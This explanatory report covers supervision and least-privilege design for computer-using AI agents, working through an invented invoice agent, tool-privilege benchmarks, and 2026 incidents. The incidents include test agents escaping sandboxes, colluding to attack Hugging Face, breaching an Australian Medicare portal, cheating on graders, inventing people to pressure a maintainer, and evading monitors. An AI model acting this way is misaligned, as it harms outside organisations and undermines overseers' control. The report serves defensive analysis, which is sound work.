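*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate computers. The supervision method affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than their ability to correct them. This favours arranging the work so that fewer problematic actions come up.

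Random audits take little time, but they seldom catch rare harmful actions. If the company read a random 1% of the invoice agent's actions, it would spend less than nine hours a year and could expect to find a harmful one about once a decade. Random audits are much better at finding common errors, like bills filed under the wrong supplier.

Auditors could learn more by testing the approvers. The company could plant one false payment request a week, which the software would never send to the bank, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. If the clerk caught about 80% of them, a year of tests would measure the clerk's true detection rate to within roughly 11 percentage points. The tests would also give the clerk false requests to find. In Li and colleagues' study, over 90% of the people who perceived the risk said the experience had made them more cautious. But none of these experiments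 followed approvers for months to see whether caution lasts.

People may get worse at catching harmful actions if *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is right that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The paper's suggestions include a second human reviewer for consequential actions. If two clerks each missed 24% of unsafe requests independently, both would miss only about 6%. In practice they would look at the same screen, and each might assume that the other had checked the account number. Their mistakes would be more independent if one of them looked up the number on an old contract without seeing the agent's request.

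## Can access be narrowed without making the agent useless?

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, cuts the number of bad requests that reach an approver. If the agent has no way to request a payment to a false account, a clerk can't approve one by mistake. The agent can still do far more than if it had no access to the bank account. But somebody has to work out which permissions a task needs. An attacker or a careless agent can use any spare permissions, and the agent will keep stopping if it has too few.

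### Why agents are harder to restrict than ordinary programs

An ordinary app can often read and write only its own part of a device's storage. Its developer can list the permissions it needs because the code does the same few things every time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why developers can't do the same for agents. A language model can behave like almost any program, depending on the request, so developers have no fixed code from which to derive a list. They also don't know the task in advance, because it comes from a user who describes it in ordinary language and may know nothing about security. Agents can therefore typically use every tool connected to them, including those the current task doesn't need.

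The quickest way to get an agent working is to run it under an existing user's login, which lets it do everything that user can do. More limited permissions exist, but most are coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, September 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a standard permission to send email doesn't specify the task or the recipient. It can also remain valid after the task ends.

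Agents are easier to restrict than people in one respect. Companies usually give staff permissions by role, because nobody could reissue them for every new task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions the task needs when assigning it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that this approach is feasible, and that an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however well it reasons.

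But text that software can read may still be ambiguous. "Sort out the overdue bills" could mean listing them, disputing them or paying them. Surapani and colleagues warn that if a language model decides which permissions a request implies, a manipulated request could lead it to grant too many. They suggest pre-approved templates for common tasks as one solution, and the invoice company might need only three or four.

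### An account, credentials and an owner

Suppose the company rebuilds the invoice agent's permissions from scratch. It first gives the agent its own account, a step that industry guidance recommends, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). The company can then tell from the logs whether the agent or the finance manager made a payment, and it can suspend the agent without locking the manager out.

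Next, the company separates the agent's login from its permission to pay. The agent can stay logged in all day with a credential that can't move money. When it needs to pay a bill, a separate service checks the request and issues a token that covers only that payment and expires after, say, five minutes, so anyone who steals the token has little time to use it. But the agent can't pay anything while that service is down.

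The account also needs a named owner. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, interviewed in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, thinks the business leader who approved the agent should be responsible for the outcome, and the head of security for what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. For the invoice agent, the owner might be the head of accounts. Surapani and colleagues want a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, because one new connection can widen its powers without a change to its code.

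### Cutting access at five levels

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a deployer can cut access. They are the tools an agent can see, whether the current step may use a tool, the details of each call, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits. (A sub-agent is another agent that does part of the job.) Here is one way to set them for the invoice agent:

| Level | New rule | Loss it prevents | Work that now fails |
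|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | No browser, no command line, no editing of supplier records | The agent replaces a supplier's account number | Fetching bills from a supplier's website |
| Step | Payment only after separate software matches the bill to an order | An email alone triggers a payment | Paying for electricity or anything else without an order |
| Details | Known accounts only, at most $10,000, never more than the order | $1,850 becomes $185,000, or money goes to a false account | Paying new suppliers, changed accounts and large bills |
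| Data | Only the current supplier's orders come back | One supplier receives another's prices | Comparing prices, or spotting one bill sent under two names |
| Sub-agent | The helper that reads attachments gets one file and no other tools | Hidden text in the file sends an email or requests a payment | Asking the supplier about an unreadable page |

The rule about steps avoids a blanket ban on payments based on untrusted text, which would block every bill payment. If the payment software takes the amount from the order, which comes from the company's own staff, and the account number from a protected list, the bill can prompt a payment but can't change where the money goes. *SkillScope* (2026) automates a similar rule for packaged agent instructions, letting a sensitive action run only when the user's current task meets a condition. It relies partly on a language model to set those conditions,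 so its rules can still contain errors of judgement.

Sub-agents need their own row because permissions can grow as work passes between agents. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment, which the agent passes to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The bank receives a valid credential, so it makes the payment. They note that a sub-agent on Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform works under the permissions of the agent's role, not a reduced version of what the user delegated.

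The agent remains useful under the new rules. In the earlier invented workload, it makes 50 payments a day. Ten go to new or changed accounts, and three exceed $10,000. If another two match no order, a clerk has to handle 15 payments, which takes half an hour at two minutes each. The agent makes the other 35, or 70%, without help.

The agent can still pay a disputed bill if it matches an order. Thirty-five payments a day of up to $10,000 each could also total $350,000, so the company needs a daily limit as well. Limits on single calls protect information even less. An agent that may look up one supplier's orders at a time could assemble the whole price list from many permitted lookups. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits what an agent learns in total to what its task requires. Running a separate session for each supplier helps, as long as the sessions don't share a memory.

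### Agents that pick stronger tools than they need

A deployer could skip much of this work if agents could be trusted not to use spare permissions. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, such as enrolling a student on a course. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three with more power than necessary, and any one of the six could finish the job. Each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error on the first call and worked on the second, while the stronger tools worked immediately. An agent failed the test if, within five turns, it used a stronger tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

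Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B failed most often, at 64.9%, followed by Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool first in only five tasks, but it chose one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. In one example, the enrolment system returned a message to retry, but Qwen3-4B instead used an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through and bypassed the usual constraints.

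All of those rates come from tasks in which the ordinary tools failed at first, so they don't measure how often agents choose stronger tools when the ordinary ones work. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the tasks in October and also ran three small models without the errors. Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of tasks without errors and 56.6% with them. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rates were 6.1% and 63.4%. Llama-3.1-8B used a stronger tool in 12.9% of tasks either way. That is far below the 55.9% that Yang and colleagues found for the same model, so the exact percentages probably depend a good deal on how researchers run a model.

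These agents didn't disobey anyone, since they were allowed to use all six tools and weren't told to prefer the weaker ones. An employee whose usual system had failed twice might also ask an administrator to force the change through. Training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably fix this. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after such training. Qwen2.5-7B became much better at refusing harmful requests, but its rate of choosing needlessly strong tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

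*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour without any errors to provoke it. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management, and the models choose tools without running them. In one test, ten models each answered 600 requests by choosing from 20 skills, which are written instructions for a type of task. The right answer was the least powerful skill that would do the job. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4. In another test of 1,543 requests, the models received the right skill, including its written limits, and had to choose the tools. Failure rates in this test ranged from 45.2% for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66.6% for GPT-5.4.

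When a broader tool was more convenient because the models had to supply fewer details, such as a folder name, they failed on 75.0% to 97.8% of requests. They chose the wrong skill only 3.3% to 16.7% of the time when the request made the necessary level of power fairly explicit.

The scoring is strict, however. In the tool test, any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counts as excessive, even if it is no more powerful than the others. Blank or unusable answers also count as failures, and they made up about a third of GPT-5.4's failures in that test. Li and colleagues estimate that no model would get both the skill and the tools exactly right more than 14.3% of the time, but this counts overly cautious choices as failures too. The benchmark is better evidence that models don't reliably follow written limits than of how often they would do damage.

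### Labelling tools by their power

Perhaps the agents simply didn't notice which tools were stronger. To find out, Parkinson and colleagues added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They ran eight models on all 544 tasks, with and without the labels. They also tried an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after an error. The table shows the results as percentages of tasks:

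| Model | Stronger tool used too early: no help | Labels only | Instruction only | Both | Finished without a stronger tool: no help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
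| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Labels describing each tool's power reduced early use of stronger tools in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had little room to improve. A dummy label giving each tool's response time didn't reduce it in any of them, so the reduction came from the information about power.

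But labels alone mostly delayed the use of stronger tools. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool and then a stronger one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the stronger one, which the benchmark doesn't count as a failure once the ordinary tools have been tried. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which then worked. The combination raised the share of tasks finished without a stronger tool in seven of the eight models, but in five of them the best result was still under a third.

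Restraint also left tasks unfinished. With labels, Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because it started calling tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only 19.9% of tasks even without labels. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A deployer would prefer that to a forced change in a live database, but somebody would still have to finish the task. The instruction, which included advice to retry, raised Claude's completion rate to 32.0%.

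Training seems to work better than labels, at least on small models. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer weaker tools, which cut its failure rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained another small model on 1,500 tasks. The share of test runs it completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and events in which it exceeded its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Tu and Tu selected the training run they reported, so a typical run might do less well, but their results show that an agent can learn to respect its limits better and finish more work at the same time.

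### Why an unused permission is a risk

These experiments show that a permission the agent has never used can still be a risk, because the agent may ignore a powerful tool for months and then use it when the ordinary one breaks.

Suppose the invoice agent also has a tool that writes payments directly into the bank's queue and skips the usual checks. The agent makes 13,000 payments a year, and the ordinary payment tool times out on 1% of them. If the agent used the stronger tool after a timeout as often as GPT-5.2 did after simulated errors in Yang and colleagues' tests, it would skip the checks about 13 times a year. At Qwen3-8B's rate, it would skip them about 84 times. These aren't forecasts, because real errors won't match the simulated ones. Most of those payments would probably be correct anyway, but the usual checks wouldn't catch the wrong ones. Without the tool, the agent couldn't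 skip the checks this way, whichever model it used.

Prompt injection adds to the risk because an attacker's message can make the agent use any permission it holds, including one that no task has needed. Tests of normal work won't reveal this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests penalizing unused permissions when the agent plans its work. The agent could then give up a permission, and software outside the agent would ensure it was revoked. Until something like that is in common use, the company can check its logs every few months and remove any permissions the agent hasn't used. It will sometimes remove a permission needed only at the end of the year, and the owner will have to restore it.

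### What enforcement costs

Researchers are much more likely to report how many attacks a restriction stops than how much ordinary work it blocks. Surapani and colleagues say that studies almost always leave out the false-denial rate, the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses. Without it, the results are hard to judge, because a system that refuses everything also stops every attack.

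In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) describes a design in which the model proposes an action, a separate gate checks it against a policy, another program runs it and a fourth component keeps a record. Each approval is valid once and only for the exact command that the gate checked. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, with a false-denial rate of 11.1%. Jing also ran 66 of the attacks against the real implementation. The overall success rate was almost the same, but the two methods often gave different results for individual attacks.

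An 11.1% false-denial rate would be hard to tolerate in an office. If it applied to all 400 of the invoice agent's daily actions, the system would wrongly refuse about 44. Assuming the denials were independent, a ten-step job would finish without a false denial only 31% of the time. With the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured for its auto mode classifier in March, the same job would do so 96% of the time. Routine office work is probably easier to judge than the cases in a security benchmark, so Jing's rate may overstate how often false denials would happen in an office.

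Predictable refusals also disrupt work less than random ones. If the rules always send payments for new suppliers to a clerk, the clerk can set aside time for them and the agent can move on to other bills. An unexpected refusal may leave a job half finished, so that a supplier who was told to expect money doesn't receive it.

False denials might even lead some agents to turn to stronger tools, as the agents in Yang and colleagues' tests did after temporary errors. Nobody tested the effect of denials directly, and a clear refusal may discourage an agent more than a busy server does. The possibility is still a reason not to restrict the ordinary payment tool while leaving a stronger one available to the agent.

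Delay matters less for an agent like this one. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a detailed check of a call's purpose and history may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, compared with microseconds for a simple firewall rule. They worry that this will slow down agents that make hundreds of calls in a session. At 200 milliseconds each, checking all 400 of the invoice agent's daily actions would add 80 seconds. The 15 payments that wait for a clerk would take much longer, especially over a weekend.

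### What companies actually do

Few companies seem to have set limits this carefully. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported by Help Net Security in October 2026, about 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system without anyone checking its work. 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

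Many of them also know less about their agents than they think. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Surapani and colleagues cite another 2026 survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. The rest would struggle to find the unused permissions they ought to remove.

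Most respondents in the larger survey thought it more important to restrict AI's access than to foresee every possible danger. But only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. Nandakumara says this is because it is hard to know what a new agent will need. Companies plan to tighten its permissions once they understand it better, he says, "but that day rarely comes."

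The survey appears to come from Nandakumara's employer, Illumio, which sells software that limits connections between computer systems and so has an interest in persuading companies that their agents have too much access. The answers are also self-reported. Three-quarters of respondents reported at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign, but that category is broad enough to include very minor ones. The gap between 84% and 49% is harder to attribute to Illumio's interest, because the same people answered both questions.

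Nandakumara advises companies to start with an agent that can reach data they must not lose, list the three or four things it needs to do, and restrict it to those. For the invoice agent, the list might be to read bills, match them to orders, write to suppliers and pay. Restricting it to these tasks would take an afternoon and remove its access to the browser and the command line. The agent could still make a payment of $185,000, because paying is on the list, so the company would also have to limit which accounts it can pay and how much.

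## Do technical limits and monitoring hold against capable agents?

The invoice agent's payment cap protects the company only if the agent can't get around it, and a monitor helps only if it is running and someone acts on its alerts. Unattended work depends on both. In 2026, agents at several AI developers broke into other organisations' systems, mostly during training and testing. In some cases they got past a limit the developer had set. In others the limit was missing because someone had set up the test wrongly. A deployer can fix a missing limit with more careful setup. But if agents can defeat limits that are correctly set up, the case for unattended work is much weaker.

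### The July attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. The agents bypassed those limits, pooled what they had learned and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

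The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Most agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but many kept attacking for days because they wrongly believed that the grading software also checked how they had found the answer. Deployers therefore can't count on an agent to stop after completing a job if it is unsure what counts as complete.

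One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. An approval that another agent can write is no safer than one the agent forges for itself. Some agents did refuse to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The sandbox failed, but the incident is much weaker evidence about monitoring, because OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after tuning the monitors it used in its investigation to catch this kind of behaviour.

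An OpenAI team had also seen warning signs in late May, when it noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who handled it didn't grasp the significance of what the team had seen. They closed some of the holes and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs. The outside investigators can't determine how bad that failure was because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

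### Tests with a missing limit

Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, began with cybersecurity tests in environments that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests dated back to April, so some of the access to the three organisations may have gone unnoticed for months. Misconfigured tests at Meta and Google also led to incidents. Google's Gemini model broke into several systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

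Something similar can happen to monitoring. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists topics from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

These cases show less about how well agents can defeat a barrier, but may be more relevant to an ordinary company. Specialists at AI developers have left test environments open by mistake, and a finance department could do the same. The company can catch many such mistakes by testing each limit before the agent starts work. Someone could try to open the payroll file from inside the invoice agent's sandbox, visit a blocked website from there and request a payment just above the cap. If any attempt succeeds, that limit is not being enforced.

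### The Medicare portal

The access to an Australian government portal in June involved both kinds of failure. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model should have used published statistics, but it gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, ran commands there, and retrieved internal files and credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

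The model got past limits set by the portal. OpenAI's account doesn't describe an escape from a sandbox. The task called for research on public websites, and the model was running without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so OpenAI had little in place to stop it from attacking the site it was supposed to read.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the model had first tried to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Those attempts failed, so it moved on to the Medicare portal. The institute's access controls worked, but they protected only the institute. An agent that tries another system whenever it is blocked will eventually find the one with the weakest controls, and only its deployer can stop the whole search.

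### The UK's 122 runs

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking challenge set mostly in simulated networks. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the count makes the problem look more widespread than it was. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and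 AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had thought that unnecessary. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. But some agents exceeded their scope even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real.

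No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, so the runs don't show whether a capable agent could have. They are evidence of what an agent may do with a connection that a deployer leaves open for a harmless reason, in this case to let the agents download tools. The maintainer's refusal in the face of a campaign of deception also supports human review. By contrast, the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The maintainer was protecting their own project, which probably made them more careful. Even so, AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

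### How long each incident ran

AISI contained its incident within about an hour, while Australia heard from OpenAI 84 days after the model accessed the portal. The two figures measure different things. AISI's hour starts with the security alert, but the agents' misbehaviour had begun up to three days earlier. OpenAI's 84 days cover both the time it took to discover the access and the time it took to tell the victim. Separating the stages gives a fairer comparison:

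| Incident | From outside access to detection | After detection | What led to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK tests | Up to 3 days | All runs stopped within about an hour | General monitoring of network traffic |
| Hugging Face | About 8 days | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day | A security alert about unusual account activity |
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 days | 29 days until OpenAI told the agency, and another 5 until the portal went offline | A review of old test and training records |

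Even after these adjustments, the UK incident was much shorter. AISI had people watching its network, although the monitoring wasn't designed for the test and couldn't block actions as they happened. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. Nobody seems to have been looking for the Medicare access until the Hugging Face incident prompted OpenAI to search its records.

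OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Services Australia, the agency responsible, saw the email about 36 hours later and took four more days to confirm the flaw.

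The notice was still inaccurate after the extra weeks of checking. Information Age quotes the 10 September email as saying there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. This was a serious omission because an agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them quickly. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and corrected the details later.

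Late detection lets a contained error become harmful, partly because an agent can use the access it has gained to get more. At Hugging Face, the agents went from controlling one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in about a day. Someone who noticed within an hour would have had only one server to clean up. Stolen credentials also work until somebody revokes them, and criminals can exploit a vulnerability an agent has found until the owner fixes it.

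Noticing cheating late during training can affect the model itself. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that the training rewarded it. If people had noticed earlier, they could have stopped the run from teaching the model to cheat.

Suppose the company limits the invoice agent to $10,000 a day, and the agent starts sending the full amount to a false account every day. If someone notices within an hour, the company loses at most $10,000. If no one notices, it loses $80,000 after eight days and $840,000 after 84 days, even though the daily limit worked throughout. A daily limit therefore keeps the total loss small only if a person or program checks every day and can revoke the credential.

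### METR's assessment of four companies

Agents inside AI companies often have broad access and work on the systems that people use to monitor them. METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026 to see whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but couldn't have made it very robust. It also concludes that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a priority.

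David Rein, a METR researcher, worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving model. He disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. According to Wiblin in *Landmark new METR report*, he found broad permissions and some work that ran outside the monitoring. But if the monitors had also read Rein's notes, as they would read a model's reasoning, they would have caught him almost at once. METR therefore thinks that disabling or fooling them would be very hard for current models, which are much weaker at stealth and strategy than at engineering.

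The main protection in early 2026 was that the agents were bad at hiding, which is risky to rely on as they improve. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The July attack is broadly consistent with METR's conclusions. Agents did a great deal of damage before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening, but OpenAI found and stopped them once it investigated.

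The four companies had some influence over what METR could publish. They could redact non-public information, and any of them could have left the project without explanation. METR stands by its conclusions, but it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that had little bearing on them. The public version is therefore more likely to be too kind to the companies than too harsh.

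### Later checks on monitoring

METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They found several new weaknesses in its monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. They also found a way that coding agents might have been able to escape their restrictions and use all of a user's permissions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The reports of the pilot don't describe any agent doing either of these things. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

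CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers also estimated the system's coverage. For models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, it could have monitored only about 75% to 94% of the agents' internal traffic. If a monitor misses 7% of the harmful actions it sees, the rate Apollo measured for auto mode, and harmful actions are spread evenly over all traffic, about 13% would go unnoticed at 94% coverage and about 30% at 75% coverage. At 75% coverage, connecting the monitor to the remaining traffic would help much more than improving its accuracy. OpenAI was already expanding coverage during the visit.

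People read very little of what the monitors flag. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Other AI models filter and summarise the rest. This might be a sensible way to use scarce attention if most flags are false alarms, but staff may not see a problem the monitors caught if the filtering models miss it. Reading flagged transcripts also can't reveal what the monitors never flagged, so a company needs random audits or planted tests as well.

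METR has also reviewed Anthropic's August assessment of misalignment risk, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could check the reasoning but not the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

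### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

The tens of thousands of incidents that Axios reported in September included attempts to escape sandboxes, get around guardrails and avoid monitors. The number comes from unnamed sources and counts any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills (2026) explains in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that it includes successful and unsuccessful attempts, in both tests and real use. Some of the tests were designed to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents so far aren't known to have caused real-world harm.

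Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce many incidents. If 5% of 400,000 runs went wrong (both figures are invented), there would be 20,000 incidents. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but Anthropic had designed the test so that the model couldn't finish the task without escaping.

The Axios figure deserves attention, though it shouldn't be used as a count of breaches. A day or two after the Hugging Face attack became public, nobody outside OpenAI could have known about the Medicare case, and the same records may contain similar cases.

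### From a developer's tests to a customer's office

There are good reasons to think customers' agents will behave better than these did. The agents at OpenAI had very hard tasks, some perhaps impossible, and the worst-behaved did an unusually large amount of reasoning on each task. All of them ran without the safeguards customers get. OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise systems in the same kind of test by a factor of more than 100. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

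But a hundredfold reduction isn't enough by itself for an agent that works all day. If Mythos 5's rate in the UK tests fell by that much, it would still overstep in about one run in 480. This estimate combines one laboratory's rate with another's reduction, so it is only an illustration. A company that builds its own agent on OpenAI's model replaces the ChatGPT software and instructions with its own, so it may not get the full benefit.

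The agents' motive would also apply in an office, since they were trying to complete a task, as an office agent does. The invoice agent is very unlikely to hack the bank, because an office task gives it little reason or opportunity to. But it might well use a stronger tool that someone left connected, as agents did in the experiments on excess privileges.

Customers are less able than OpenAI to notice a failure. OpenAI has security staff, complete logs and the means to search billions of past runs, and it still took up to 55 days to find the Medicare access. A small company may keep its agent's logs for 30 days and never read them. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how bad an undetected failure can get than of how often one will happen in an office.

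Developers' test agents also had access to computing clusters, internal credentials and the open internet. An invoice agent that can connect only to the bank, the mail server and the order database has far fewer systems to attack. A general assistant with a browser and its owner's passwords works in conditions closer to those of the test agents, so its deployer should take these incidents more seriously.

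### What the developers changed

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI isolated the main model responsible and paused part of its training work. It began moving risky workloads into more isolated sandboxes with tighter limits on internet access. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For its most capable models, known as Astra-class, the requirement also covers other tool use. Serious alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

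The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful of these for other deployers to copy, because it makes stopping the default when nobody is sure what is going on. It would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the damage grew over days, but it would be too slow to stop a single fraudulent payment, so payments still need a check before they go through.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in a training run got past a network restriction. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer. If the Press Trust of India is right, OpenAI's agents could still get past one of its limits after the August changes, but this time OpenAI stopped the run within days.

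After the Medicare access, the company apologised to the Australian parliament. It had already published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, which puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". Tom's Hardware notes that this track calls for an initial public notice "as soon as possible" but allows delay for security reasons. Public disclosure can reasonably wait until a security hole is closed, but the system's owner needs a private warning right away, and this is the step that went wrong in Australia.

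Anthropic has focused on outside scrutiny. METR is investigating Anthropic's test incidents, and Accenture will place evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already do business together. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial ties to the companies they examine. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators.

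AISI is restricting internet access in its hacking tests and adding monitoring that can block actions while a test runs. It will also check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

These measures address the known causes, but there is little independent evidence yet that they work. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, before most of the changes were made. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of the four companies in late 2026. Australia's government plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).
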